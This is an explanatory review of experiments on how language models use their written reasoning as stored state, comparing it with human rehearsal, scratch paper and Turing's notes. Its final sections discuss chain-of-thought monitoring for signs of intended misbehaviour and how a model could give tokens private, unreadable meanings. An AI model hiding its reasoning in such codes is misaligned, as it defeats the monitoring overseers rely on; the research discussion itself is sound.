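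Without written reasoning, the models had to gather all the records at once. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of 12 groups of models was 100% with three records but 0% with 20. Writing a list helped a lot, but the models still had to find the right record each time. If each search fails 1% of the time, a model will list all 20 records correctly only about 82% of the time. Searches probably fail more often in longer texts, which would explain why accuracy fell in those texts even when the models wrote lists.

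## Experiments on reasoning tokens as stored state

A model may write down an intermediate result without using it. It could reach the answer some other way, and the written steps could help only by giving it more forward passes. To test whether the model uses what it wrote, researchers delete or change reasoning tokens, or control which ones later passes can use.

### Keeping only the results

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on two tasks. One was long multiplication. The other was to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The usual method works out the best total for each square, which is the square's own number plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left. If the grid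 has 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 5 below, the best totals are 1 and 4 in the top row and 3 and 9 below.

The model multiplied almost perfectly when it wrote out the steps. Without them, it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones.

The researchers then removed every token, such as the word "carry", that was neither a number nor a symbol, and trained the model on what was left. People could no longer read the text, but the model did about as well as before. Next, they replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector that encoded the whole number. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. On four-by-five grids, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers, accuracy fell by 9%.

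Both changes shorten the text, which reduces the number of forward passes. If accuracy depended on that number, it should have dropped in multiplication too. But the researchers trained the model on each shortened format, so we can't conclude that every model could reason without the words. The method was also the same for every problem, and a model facing an unfamiliar problem may need words to work out what to calculate.

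There was also a limit to how few results the model could write and remain accurate. On five-by-five grids, the researchers merged neighbouring totals, so the model sometimes had to do three rounds of comparing and adding between one stored vector and the next. It still managed this with one- or two-digit totals, but its accuracy on larger totals fell almost to zero. This makes sense if a single pass can do only a limited amount of work before it has to store a result.

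### Changing a stored value

Zhu and colleagues also replaced one intermediate number with a random one and let the model continue. In one problem, 8,493 × 7, the model had worked out 3 × 7 = 21 and written a carry of 2, which the researchers changed to 4. The next column came to 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. If it had worked out the product from the original numbers, it would still have written 59,451.

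Such changes carried through to the answer more often in the grid task than in multiplication. They failed most often because the model used a shortcut. In one case, the model was multiplying 7,967 by a 1 in the thousands place, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product. It had apparently learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1, without using the intermediate digits it had been trained to write.

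Zhang and colleagues inserted false values into the written states of the models described earlier, which tracked 60 possible states. One of the models' tasks was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 60, as people do with minutes on a clock. The models still wrote the next state almost perfectly when the false value was in an older state, but their accuracy fell to 1.7% when it was in the latest one.

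That is about what guessing among 60 states would give, but the models may not have been guessing. If a clock shows 20 minutes past the hour and someone changes the record to 25, adding 10 minutes gives 35 instead of 30. In all of these tasks, a model that correctly updates a false state always gets the wrong result. The earlier states made no difference because the next state depends only on the latest one and the new input.

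The researchers then trained models on text in which the latest state was sometimes false, and accuracy with a false latest state rose to 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models learned to retrieve the correct state from the internal results at the previous position, where they had computed it before writing the token. If so, a model may be able to recover the stored value from earlier tokens even when the latest one is false.

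### Following the state inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also compared which units became active in the models' late feed-forward networks. Almost the same units were active when two different lists of inputs led to the same state, but almost entirely different units were active when similar lists led to different states. The models seem to have represented the state itself, not just the inputs that led to it.

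A single pass could also compute states before the model wrote them. After the researchers trained models on examples with some states missing, they could find the next state and the two after it in the vector at the last position. The later states appeared in higher layers, as one would expect if each further step takes more layers. The result shows that a model doesn't always have to write down every state.

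Writing out each state helped much more than adding forward passes alone. Models given pause tokens, which record no results, handled somewhat longer lists than ordinary transformers but failed as the lists grew. Models that wrote out each state were almost perfect on lists of the lengths they had seen in training.

Transformers that wrote out their intermediate states did much worse on lists longer than those they were trained on. One trained on lists of up to 20 inputs solved 99% of lists of 20, 87% of lists of 22, 24% of lists of 24, and none of the lists of 30. An LSTM, an older kind of network that passes an internal state from step to step, solved them all. The written states gave the transformer everything it needed to continue, so it must have failed for another reason. It may have lost track of which input came next.

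### Asking for a number that is not in the text

Models recall things in their prompts far better than people do. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect memory on all ten of its tasks, including repeating digits. Huang, Sun and colleagues asked whether models could also remember something they had never written down (*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, 2025).

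They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After an acknowledgement that the model had chosen one, they asked whether the number was 1. In other trials they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. Someone who picks a number and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of the ten, so the chances of a yes should add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1$$

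For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always said no. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a total of 1.09, close to 1. But its total was 2.18 when it had to choose a number from 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it had to choose one from 1 to 20, so the result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

When models said yes, they usually said it to 7. With less random token sampling, the same GPT-4o said yes to 7 about 90% of the time and to other numbers very rarely. It could do this without storing a number, because the same request can lead it to 7 every time. But it can't keep a random choice that has left no trace in the text, because the next pass couldn't recover the number.

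Huang and colleagues also had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still did so in 72.5% of games when the researchers named the object with every question and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties. The lack of a named object therefore explains only some of the contradictions, and many of the others must have come from mistakes in comparing things.

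In a third task, the models had to perform a number trick without writing out the steps. The player starts with four numbers, for example 2, 5, 1, 7, and repeats them to make eight. The player moves some from the front to the back, which might give 5, 1, 7, 2, 5, 1, 7, 2, and then moves the first three somewhere into the middle, so that the list begins and ends with 2. The player sets the first 2 aside and removes numbers until only the last one is left, so the two must match.

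Without writing out the steps, no model got matching numbers in more than 26% of trials, and most did so in less than 6%. Writing them out raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 2.7% to 32%. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini succeeded in only 54. More than two thirds of o4-mini's successes involved the number 7, so it may not have followed the trick properly in all of them.

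Huang and colleagues conclude that models have no internal working memory and that written reasoning gets around this. The results are consistent with that, but the trick doesn't separate storage from computation, because a model that writes out the list after every move both keeps the list available and gets many more forward passes in which to rearrange it.

### Carrying a short stretch of text forward

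If reasoning tokens store state, a model should be able to continue after losing most of them, as long as the remaining ones contain what it needs. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Markovian Thinker* with a method called Delethink. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software deletes all the reasoning except the first 100 tokens of the first chunk and roughly the last 4,000 of the latest one. The model then continues from the original question and the remaining tokens. With five chunks, it can write about 24,000 tokens.

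The software also clears the key-value cache, which removes the model's earlier internal results. The counting experiment by Shan and colleagues showed that models can use such results even when they aren't visible in the words. When the software processes the remaining 4,000 tokens again, it calculates new internal results without the deleted text. The model must therefore work out again anything it still needs that isn't in those tokens.

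A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason with Delethink, did at least as well on competition mathematics as the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens available. It also beat a version limited to 8,000 tokens in total, so it was using the later chunks. Several larger models kept most of their usual performance under Delethink without special training.

How much text the models needed to keep depended on the model and the task. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, R1-Distill models did about equally well whether they kept 1,000 or 7,000 tokens, while Qwen3-30B-A3B did better when it kept more. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models rarely finished. The researchers also tried crosswords, because the solver has to keep track of all the words filled in so far. Deleting old text made little difference on 7-by-7 puzzles but lowered accuracy on 14-by-14 ones.

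This is good evidence that models can reason for a long time without their full history, but weaker evidence about how much state they need. The researchers estimate that 8,000 tokens fill nearly 20 textbook pages, so the usual 4,000 would fill about ten. The question also stays in the prompt, which lets a model recalculate something it has lost.

Aghajohari and colleagues also tried making models write more. Whenever a model finished early, they removed its ending, added "Wait" and had it continue. In one test, accuracy fell steadily as the average length grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. In one example, the model reached the correct answer, 113, and confirmed it twice, then reopened the problem and changed its answer to 15.

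### Writing new reasoning or keeping the old

The experiments so far change the text while the model is working on one problem. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied models that take a series of actions. They separately varied whether a model reasons before each action (*generating*) and whether its earlier reasoning stays in the prompt (*retaining*).

In their task, the model controls a small file system with three log files and a report, each of which may be locked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns. The first message lists which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a message names a file whose lock has switched but doesn't include its new state. If beta.log starts locked and two of these messages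 name it, it is locked again after the second.

All the messages and commands stayed in the prompt, so a model could always work out the locks from the beginning. Its earlier reasoning could save it work but not give it new facts.

The researchers measured how many of the model's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. Besides its reasoning, the model usually wrote a short note above each command, and in some conditions only these notes stayed in the prompt:

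| New reasoning? | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, notes and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in short episodes, generating new reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining the old reasoning as well lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In episodes of 16 turns with seven switches, retaining the old reasoning lowered the rate by a statistically reliable 2.8 points.

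Keeping earlier reasoning had other benefits, even in short episodes. Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task 65% of the time when it kept its earlier reasoning and 53% when it didn't, mainly because it left the report locked more often. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was available and about 8,300 when it wasn't. It may have reused old conclusions instead of working them out again, which would be a benefit of storage that the error rate doesn't measure.

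Earlier text helped much more when the model couldn't do any new reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions for each model and had the model give a command immediately, without new reasoning. With only the earlier commands in the prompt, Qwen3-8B gave 21 unsafe commands and Qwen3.5-9B gave 39. With all the earlier text, each gave five. The notes alone helped almost as much as the notes and the reasoning together.

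This improvement came partly from Qwen3.5-9B moving fewer log files. It made 24 safe moves when it had all its earlier text but no new reasoning, compared with 67 safe moves and four unsafe ones when it had new reasoning but none of the old.

### Notes that go out of date

A note records the locks as they were when the model wrote it. To see what happens when a lock changes later, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points for each model where its last note about a file correctly described the file as unlocked. They compared what the model did next with and without an added message that the file's lock had switched. Moving the file was safe unless the lock had switched.

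| New reasoning? | Notes kept? | Qwen3-8B, safe moves | Qwen3-8B, unsafe moves | Qwen3.5-9B, safe moves | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe moves |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No | No | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Yes | No | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file 36 times when its note was right and 31 times when the note was wrong. The announcement made little difference, even though it was the latest message in the prompt. Removing the notes reduced the unsafe moves from 31 to 10, but it reduced the safe ones by about as much. Qwen3.5-9B had less of this problem, making slightly fewer unsafe moves with the notes than without them.

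New reasoning made both models respond more to the announcement. Qwen3.5-9B almost stopped moving the file and often checked its lock instead. Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves. In each case, the same file had switched earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had switched "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked.

The researchers suspected that Qwen3-8B was confusing the new announcement with the earlier one. They labelled each announcement with its place in the episode, such as "Event after command 4", and added a sentence explaining that each was a separate event. In a new run, this halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned, but had no clear effect when it didn't. The labels gave no lock values, so the model still had to work those out, but they put the history in a form that was easier to reason from.

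A model still had to find and apply the notes even when they were correct. When a note recorded that a file was locked, and nothing had changed since, keeping the notes reduced Qwen3-8B's attempts to move the file from 19 of 75 to 3 of 75 without any new reasoning. The notes therefore worked as storage as long as the stored value didn't need updating.

### Accurate tables and other substitutes

New reasoning gives a model extra passes and also tells it something about the files. To separate these, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 prompts for each model and put different text in the place of the reasoning. The table shows how many of the model's attempts to move or delete a file were unsafe:

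| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| An accurate table of the files | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots added length without helping, so the benefit depended on what the reasoning contained. The result with the accurate table is more surprising because, right before the command, the table listed where each file was and whether it was locked. If the models failed only because they had lost track of the locks, the table should have solved the problem.

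When the researchers asked whether a particular file was locked, both models used the table to answer almost perfectly. But Qwen3-8B often moved files that the table listed as locked. The table also made it check files much less and move them much more, so it made more unsafe attempts in total, even though a smaller share of its attempts were unsafe.

When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning in the original episodes, which had no table, 106 of its 112 unsafe attempts on log files involved a file whose lock hadn't switched since the text last said it was locked. The prompt already contained the right value in those cases, so losing track of the switches wasn't the main problem here either. When the model did reason, the reasoning apparently helped it connect the locks to the rules of the task, as well as keep track of them.

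This makes the proofs about written steps less relevant here. Following a lock through a series of switches is the same kind of problem as tracking a running parity, but with only three switches, a single pass could handle it in principle. Most of the errors also occurred in cases that required no updating.

### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the models reasoning that contradicted their own history. They made two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, and had the model write its reasoning for each. They swapped the two pieces of reasoning before the model wrote the command.

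With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked file. When the researchers replaced its reasoning for the locked file with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked file, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the same swap, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. The prompt still said that the file was locked, but with the reasoning held fixed, that statement changed the outcome in at most two pairs.

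The researchers also tried pairs in which the file's lock had switched once. Qwen3-8B again acted on the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file in either case.

Changing only the stated lock value had almost no effect. The researchers swapped "locked" and "unlocked" in the model's finished reasoning wherever either word described the file. The swap changed, in only one pair, whether the model moved the file. In one example, the edited text described alpha.log as unlocked but still included an instruction not to touch it, and the model left it alone.

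This result differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, whose model changed its later figures when they altered a carry, because the change came at a different point. The altered carry came before the column that used it. In the file task, the model had already used the lock value to decide what to do, and the decision was also in the text. The command then depended on that decision, and the model no longer needed the lock value, as with the old states in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

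### Storage that lasts for one turn

Mouseli and Moayedi call their paper *Computation, Not Memory* because most of the benefit came from new reasoning and little from old reasoning. The title fairly describes memory between turns in short episodes, but the swap shows that the model uses its text as storage within a turn. Some passes work out what to do and write it down, and the passes that produce the command use this conclusion. If those later passes had worked it out again from the history, they would have detected that the swapped reasoning was wrong.

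Reasoning that provided both computation and storage worked much better than either the dots or the table. The dots gave the model more passes without a stored result, and the table gave it a stored state without the computation that connects it to a command. However, the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning doesn't hold the amount of computation fixed, and these models may not be able to use extra passes well when they come from a row of dots.

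Old reasoning may also matter more in other tasks. Here, a model that lost its notes could always reread the full list of events. Agents on long jobs often work from a shortened or summarised history, where a note may be the only record of a detail. Delethink kept the question in the prompt but dropped the old reasoning, and the results on large crosswords show that this can hurt performance when there is a lot to keep track of.

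Nearly all the models in these experiments are small or old compared with the strongest models of 2026. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the main comparison with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. New reasoning reduced unsafe attempts at every size, by 26 percentage points for the smallest model and 11.5 for the largest. A much larger model might keep track of three switches and obey the rules without writing anything, so this task would reveal little about how it uses its reasoning. To test such a model, researchers would need a task long enough that it fails without written steps, and they would again have to vary what it writes separately from what it keeps.

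## Comparing a model's reasoning text with rehearsal and with scratch paper

A caller repeating a phone number, a person multiplying on paper and a model writing out its reasoning all have to keep information available for a later step. The table compares the three on the same questions. Its last column describes a standard transformer whose software does not remove any of the text.

| Question | Silently repeated words | Marks on paper | Reasoning tokens |
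|---|---|---|---|
| Does an item fade unless repeated? | People often lose it within seconds when they do something else, but psychologists dispute whether time is the cause | No | No |
| Must someone reproduce it for it to survive? | Disputed; repetition seems to help with short lists | No | No |
| Is there another store? | Yes: attention, mental pictures and long-term memory | Yes: the writer's own memory | None that survives without the text |
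| What limits capacity? | A handful of items, fewer if they are hard to say | Space, and the effort of writing and looking | The maximum length of the text, and finding the right entry in it |
| What happens to a wrong entry? | The person may repeat it and so strengthen it | It stays until someone corrects it | It stays, though the model can add a correction |
| What happens to an outdated entry? | The person stops repeating it and usually loses it | The person can cross it out | It stays next to the new one |
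| Does the user need labels or layout? | For a simple list, the order is enough | Often | Often |

### Output that comes back as input

Like the caller repeating the number, a model produces words in sequence and then uses its own output as input. On paper, by contrast, a person can write figures anywhere, in any order, or draw a diagram.

A caller who rehearses a seven-digit phone number has to keep repeating it. At three digits a second, that is nearly 13 repetitions in half a minute. A model that has written the number once has it in the input to every later pass, and the digits are still the same tokens after 10,000 more. So the model doesn't need to renew an item before it is lost, which is what rehearsal is supposed to do.

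The comparison with rehearsal fails even if rehearsal does little for human memory. If Souza and Oberauer are right that repeating words barely protects them from being forgotten, then people and models are alike in not needing repetition. But then something other than rehearsal keeps the words in memory, and rehearsal can't explain how tokens hold state either.

Software may still delete a model's text. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that the standard prompt format for their two Qwen models drops the reasoning from earlier turns by default. Delethink keeps little more than the last 4,000 tokens of each chunk, so a result from early in the reasoning survives only if it appears again in that stretch. To keep it through 24,000 tokens, the model would have to write it four more times. This is the closest a model comes to needing rehearsal, but the text is lost all at once, and writing the result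 more than once in the same stretch doesn't preserve it any better.

### Why a model might repeat a value

Models repeat themselves even when no text is about to be deleted. For example, a model may write that the first product is 282, work out the second product, and then write 282 again before adding the two. The original 282 hasn't faded, so repeating it must have some purpose other than refreshing it, if it has any.

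Writing a value again may save the model a search. Attention has to find an older entry among everything else in the text, and that can fail, as it did when models listed records from long documents. A value the model has just written is at the current position and doesn't need finding. A new copy also enters at the first layer, so every layer can process it, whereas fetching an old value uses up a layer.

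Repeating a value can also change the form of the problem. Writing "282 + 1410" puts both numbers next to the operation that applies to them. Kirsh gives a similar example of copying a line within a long proof, where the original line is still available too.

Repeating 282 may instead just give the model extra passes, or the model may be following a habit of the people whose writing it was trained on. One could test whether the second 282 matters by keeping the first and replacing the second with filler of the same length. If accuracy fell, the repetition must have helped, but not by stopping the first 282 from fading.

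Repetition can also introduce errors. If a model copies a number correctly 99.9% of the time and always works from the latest copy, there is about a 90% chance that it will make 100 copies without an error. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation had a similar problem, with rehearsal sometimes putting the wrong word back into memory. A model that goes back to the original number avoids this problem.

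### Marks that stay on the page

Reasoning tokens, like figures on scratch paper and unlike rehearsed ones, last without any effort. They can also be reread, and someone else can alter them and so change the answer. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model's product came out 20 too high, as it would for a person who relied on the altered figure.

The comparison is older than language models. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, tried to describe everything a person does when computing a number, and designed an imaginary machine that could do the same. The machine works on a paper tape divided into squares that can each hold one symbol. Some of the symbols are the digits of the answer, and the rest are erasable "rough notes" to help the memory.

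Unlike a person writing in pencil, a standard language model can't erase what it has written. If it writes 242 for a product that should be 282, it can only add the correction further on, and both figures remain in its input.

Paper also has two dimensions, which people use when they multiply in columns. Turing argued that the second dimension is never essential, because people can do any such calculation on a single line. A model's text is also a single line, so it needs something to replace the columns. One of Turing's example machines writes digits only on every second square and uses the squares between them for marks that keep its place.

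People use labels for the same purpose, but labels can fail when there are too many of them. In Turing's example of numbered theorems, a reader can find Theorem 12 at a glance. But to check a reference to Theorem 157767733443477, the reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

A transformer's attention compares the current query with every earlier key at once, so it doesn't have to go along the line like this. But similar entries can still confuse a model, and labels can help, as they did for Qwen3-8B with the announcements in the file task.

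### A whiteboard and no memory

Levy and colleagues nevertheless object to the word "scratchpad", because paper only supplements a person's memory, while a model has only the text to carry information from one step to the next. Suppose the person in their whiteboard room, who forgets everything every ten seconds, has to multiply 47 by 36. They might work out 6 × 7 = 42 and 6 × 4 + 4 = 28 in one interval and write only 282. Ten seconds later, they have to work out from the board alone what 282 is and what to do next.

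In a shorter, plainer version of their paper, Levy and colleagues add a detail that makes the story more like a real transformer. Before each interval, the person rereads the board from the beginning and tries to predict each word before seeing it. This recreates the thinking that led to each word. The key-value cache saves the results of this rereading so the software doesn't have to repeat it.

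Rereading its reasoning text can give a model more than the words themselves. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes experiments on arithmetic word problems in which researchers took the internal vector at a single token of a model's written reasoning and inserted it into another run. Vectors from certain tokens led to correct solutions with much shorter text. The researchers conclude that internal states can hold useful reasoning that the written steps don't fully show.

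That still doesn't give the model a second memory like a person's. A person who loses the page may still remember 282, but if the software deletes a token and clears the cache, the token's vectors disappear too.

The objection is sound but easy to overstate, because the user's input is also part of the state. A model that has lost its reasoning can often start again from that input, much as a person can recalculate a lost figure from the original problem. But only the reasoning tokens hold what the prompt doesn't determine, such as a random choice. They are also the only practical place to keep results that take too many steps to rework in a single pass.

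The objection also depends on the model's design. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a model that processes text in chunks. After a chunk, it can generate a thought in ordinary words, compress that thought into a state of fixed size, and add the state to its representation of the next chunk. The words themselves never join the text that the main model works from.

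### Turing's note of instructions

Turing used an interrupted worker for a similar purpose in 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations. He first said that the computer's next action depended on the symbols in view and on the computer's "state of mind". A state of mind was a vague basis for a mathematical theory, so he looked for something physical to replace it.

Turing's computer, a person calculating by hand, can always stop and forget the work, as long as they leave a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines a computer who does this after every step, so each note must enable them to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together make up what Turing calls the "state formula", and each state formula determines the next one.

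Someone multiplying 47 by 36 with no memory of the earlier steps has to write down instructions as well as figures. After writing 282, they might note that the first row is finished, and that they should now multiply 7 by 3 and put the last digit in the tens place. People using ordinary scratch paper leave most of this out because they remember it.

Reasoning text contains instructions as well as figures, and the instructions seem to matter. Mouseli and Moayedi examined which sentences in a model's old notes helped it when it couldn't reason again. Sentences with action words prevented more unsafe commands than sentences that only gave the value of a lock, though the difference was clear for only one of the two models. An accurate table of the files, with values but no plan, also helped much less than the model's own reasoning. These results suggest that reasoning text is more like Turing's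 note than a page of figures.

A model's use of reasoning text differs in three ways from the way Turing's human computer uses notes. Turing assumes that the note is always complete, but a model may fail to write down something it will need. Each new note replaces the old one, whereas a model's abandoned plans stay in its text. A transformer can also use its whole text in every pass, while the human computer can take in only a limited number of symbols at once.

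Turing also explains why a person's limited mind doesn't limit their calculations very much. The person can write more symbols on the tape instead of using more complicated states of mind, much as a transformer with a fixed number of layers can write more tokens.

### Wrong and outdated entries

Paper and tokens preserve a wrong figure just as well as a right one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes a common result, in which the later steps fit together well but all build on an early mistake. It represents this with the equation

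$$e_{t+1} = J_t\, e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error after step $t$, $J_t$ describes how much of that error the next step passes on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error. In the simplest case, where $J_t$ is a single number, an error shrinks if $J_t$ is between −1 and 1 and grows if $J_t$ is outside that range. The equation is a way of thinking about mistakes, and nobody has measured $J_t$ in a model's reasoning.

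In some calculations, later steps correct an earlier mistake. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess and keep averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess. Starting from 1.5, this gives 1.4167 and then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Someone who writes 1.9 instead of 1.5 by mistake gets 1.4763, 1.4155 and then 1.4142, so the mistake adds only one round. In a running parity, however, one wrong value makes all the later ones wrong, unless a second mistake cancels the first.

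Like a person, a model can also recover from a wrong figure by checking its work against the problem. But a person may have some memory of the right figure, which could make them suspect the wrong one, while a model has to find the conflict in its text or recompute the figure.

Forgetting helps when an intermediate result becomes outdated. Someone who keeps a running total in their head can stop repeating the old total when they reach a new one, and will probably soon forget the old one. In a model's reasoning text, the old total remains as available as the new one, so the model has to choose the right one each time it needs the total.

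Reasoning text doesn't always help a model give the current value when that value has changed. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether particular files were locked, and measured how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Without reasoning, the model scored 0.99 when the last value in the text was still correct, but 0.28 when later switches had reversed it. A score that far below chance means the model tended to give the old value. With reasoning, it scored 0.77 on reversed values. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on reversed values with or without reasoning.

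This is another reason not to treat all repetition as rehearsal. When a model writes "beta.log is locked" for the second time, it may have computed that the file was unlocked and locked again in between, so the repeated sentence can record a new result.

### Working memory or program variables

Some researchers name the text by its function instead of comparing it with rehearsal or scratch paper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it *working memory*, by which they mean a store of intermediate results that can be used in further reasoning. They want developers to monitor models' reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, which can work only if important reasoning appears in the text. They argue that for hard enough tasks it must appear there, because in a transformer any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the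 tokens.

Human working memory is a poor guide to how a model's reasoning text stores results. The text can hold thousands of results and keeps them all, whereas people can hold only a few items and lose them easily. Baddeley and Hitch's working memory also includes an executive that does the reasoning, but in a model the forward passes do the reasoning, not the text. The text counts as working memory under the definition that Korbak and colleagues give, but so does a sheet of paper in use.

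*Computation, Not Memory* does not contradict this view, although its title seems to. Mouseli and Moayedi use "memory" to mean memory between turns, while Korbak and colleagues use it to mean results carried from one pass to a later one.

Zhu and colleagues compare the tokens to variables in a computer program. A variable holds a value that later steps use, so changing the value changes the result. The comparison does not imply that the values fade or that only a few will fit. It also leaves open what form a value takes, which fits their finding that a model could use a vector in place of written digits.

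They use the same idea to explain why meaningless filler sometimes helps. The model may store intermediate results in the internal vectors at the filler's positions. If so, this storage is more limited than writing, because filler can't carry a result back to the first layer.

Variables are an imperfect comparison as well. In most programming languages, giving x a new value removes the old one, but a model's text is more like a list of every value x has had. A program also comes with instructions, whereas a model with an unfamiliar problem first has to determine what sort of program it needs, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and the words they removed may help with that. They also found that models sometimes took a shortcut instead of using a written value. The tokens that hold values are easy to identify in a multiplication but much harder to identify in a page of ordinary prose.

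Pan and colleagues describe the tokens as external memory. They compare the model to a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from step to step, except that the model's state is text. But they also suggest, based on experiments with filler, that the meaning of the tokens may matter less than the computing time they provide. These explanations may hold for different tasks, but they can't both be the main explanation of the same improvement. If the contents of the tokens make no difference to the answer, the improvement doesn't come from storage. In the file task the contents did matter, because the model's own reasoning helped and a row of dots didn't.

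"Working memory" is the more useful label for explaining why a transformer needs text in long calculations. "Variables" implies more precisely what should happen when somebody changes an entry, so it is easier to show where that label is wrong. In the file task, changing the written value of a lock hardly ever changed the command, because the model had already used the value to reach a decision.

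### State and readable meaning

An entry in the reasoning text can work as state even if the model uses it differently from how a reader would understand it. Levy and colleagues show this with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. The person at the whiteboard, who has to find the ninth, could write 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. They could also write 11, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 23, 31, 44, as long as they add 10 to each number when they write it and subtract 10 when they read it. At the end they would subtract 10 from 44 and report 34.

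An observer who recognised the pattern might try to help by changing the 23 to 13, the true seventh number. The person would read the 13 as 3, add it to 8 to get 11, and write 21. The observer would be pleased, because 21 is the true eighth number. But in the next interval the person would read 3 and 11, and would report 14 instead of 34.

A private code could also use words. If someone writes "CHECK" on the board to mark where to resume, an observer might take it as a reminder to check the last step. Even the uncoded sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 contains the results of the additions but omits the additions themselves.

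The characters on a screen don't fully determine the model's input either. Boman points out that different sequences of tokens can produce the same characters. For example, a vocabulary might allow "57" as a single token or as a 5 followed by a 7. A reader couldn't tell which of these the model had in its text, though they are different inputs and could lead to different results.

Korbak and colleagues accept that models could in principle give tokens meanings that people can't decode. They think current models mostly don't, because models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words as people do. Levy and colleagues suggest that a private code might also go against this training or take extra computation. But developers often reward reasoning models only for their final answers, so the models have no direct reason to keep the text readable. Korbak and colleagues warn that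 models could drift away from legible English if developers do much more of this reward-based training.

Experiments that alter the reasoning text can provide some evidence about whether the model uses the text's ordinary meaning. If the answer changes at all, the model must have used the altered entry in some way. If it changes in line with the entry's ordinary meaning, the model probably used that meaning. The altered carry had the effect a reader would expect, which isn't surprising because the researchers had trained the model to write its working in this form. The swapped reasoning in the file task also had the expected effect, even though the models there used their own words.

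A reader may understand every word of the reasoning text and still miss part of the state, as the counting experiment by Shan and colleagues showed. Levy and colleagues doubt that the same text can always serve as both state and explanation. The entries that best help a model continue may be repetitive or obscure to people, and a model required to write a clear account could leave out something it needs.

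They also call the gap between readable text and working state foreign to human experience. That seems too strong, because a stranger reading the unlabelled notes from Cary and Carlson's experiment might not have been able to tell which result was which.

A stranger reading someone's scratch paper could ask the writer about an entry. Asking a model about an entry in its reasoning text is less reliable. Mouseli and Moayedi found that when a model did not reason first, its answer about a lock and its command to move the file depended on different parts of the prompt. So a model may answer correctly about an entry without showing what its next action will depend on.
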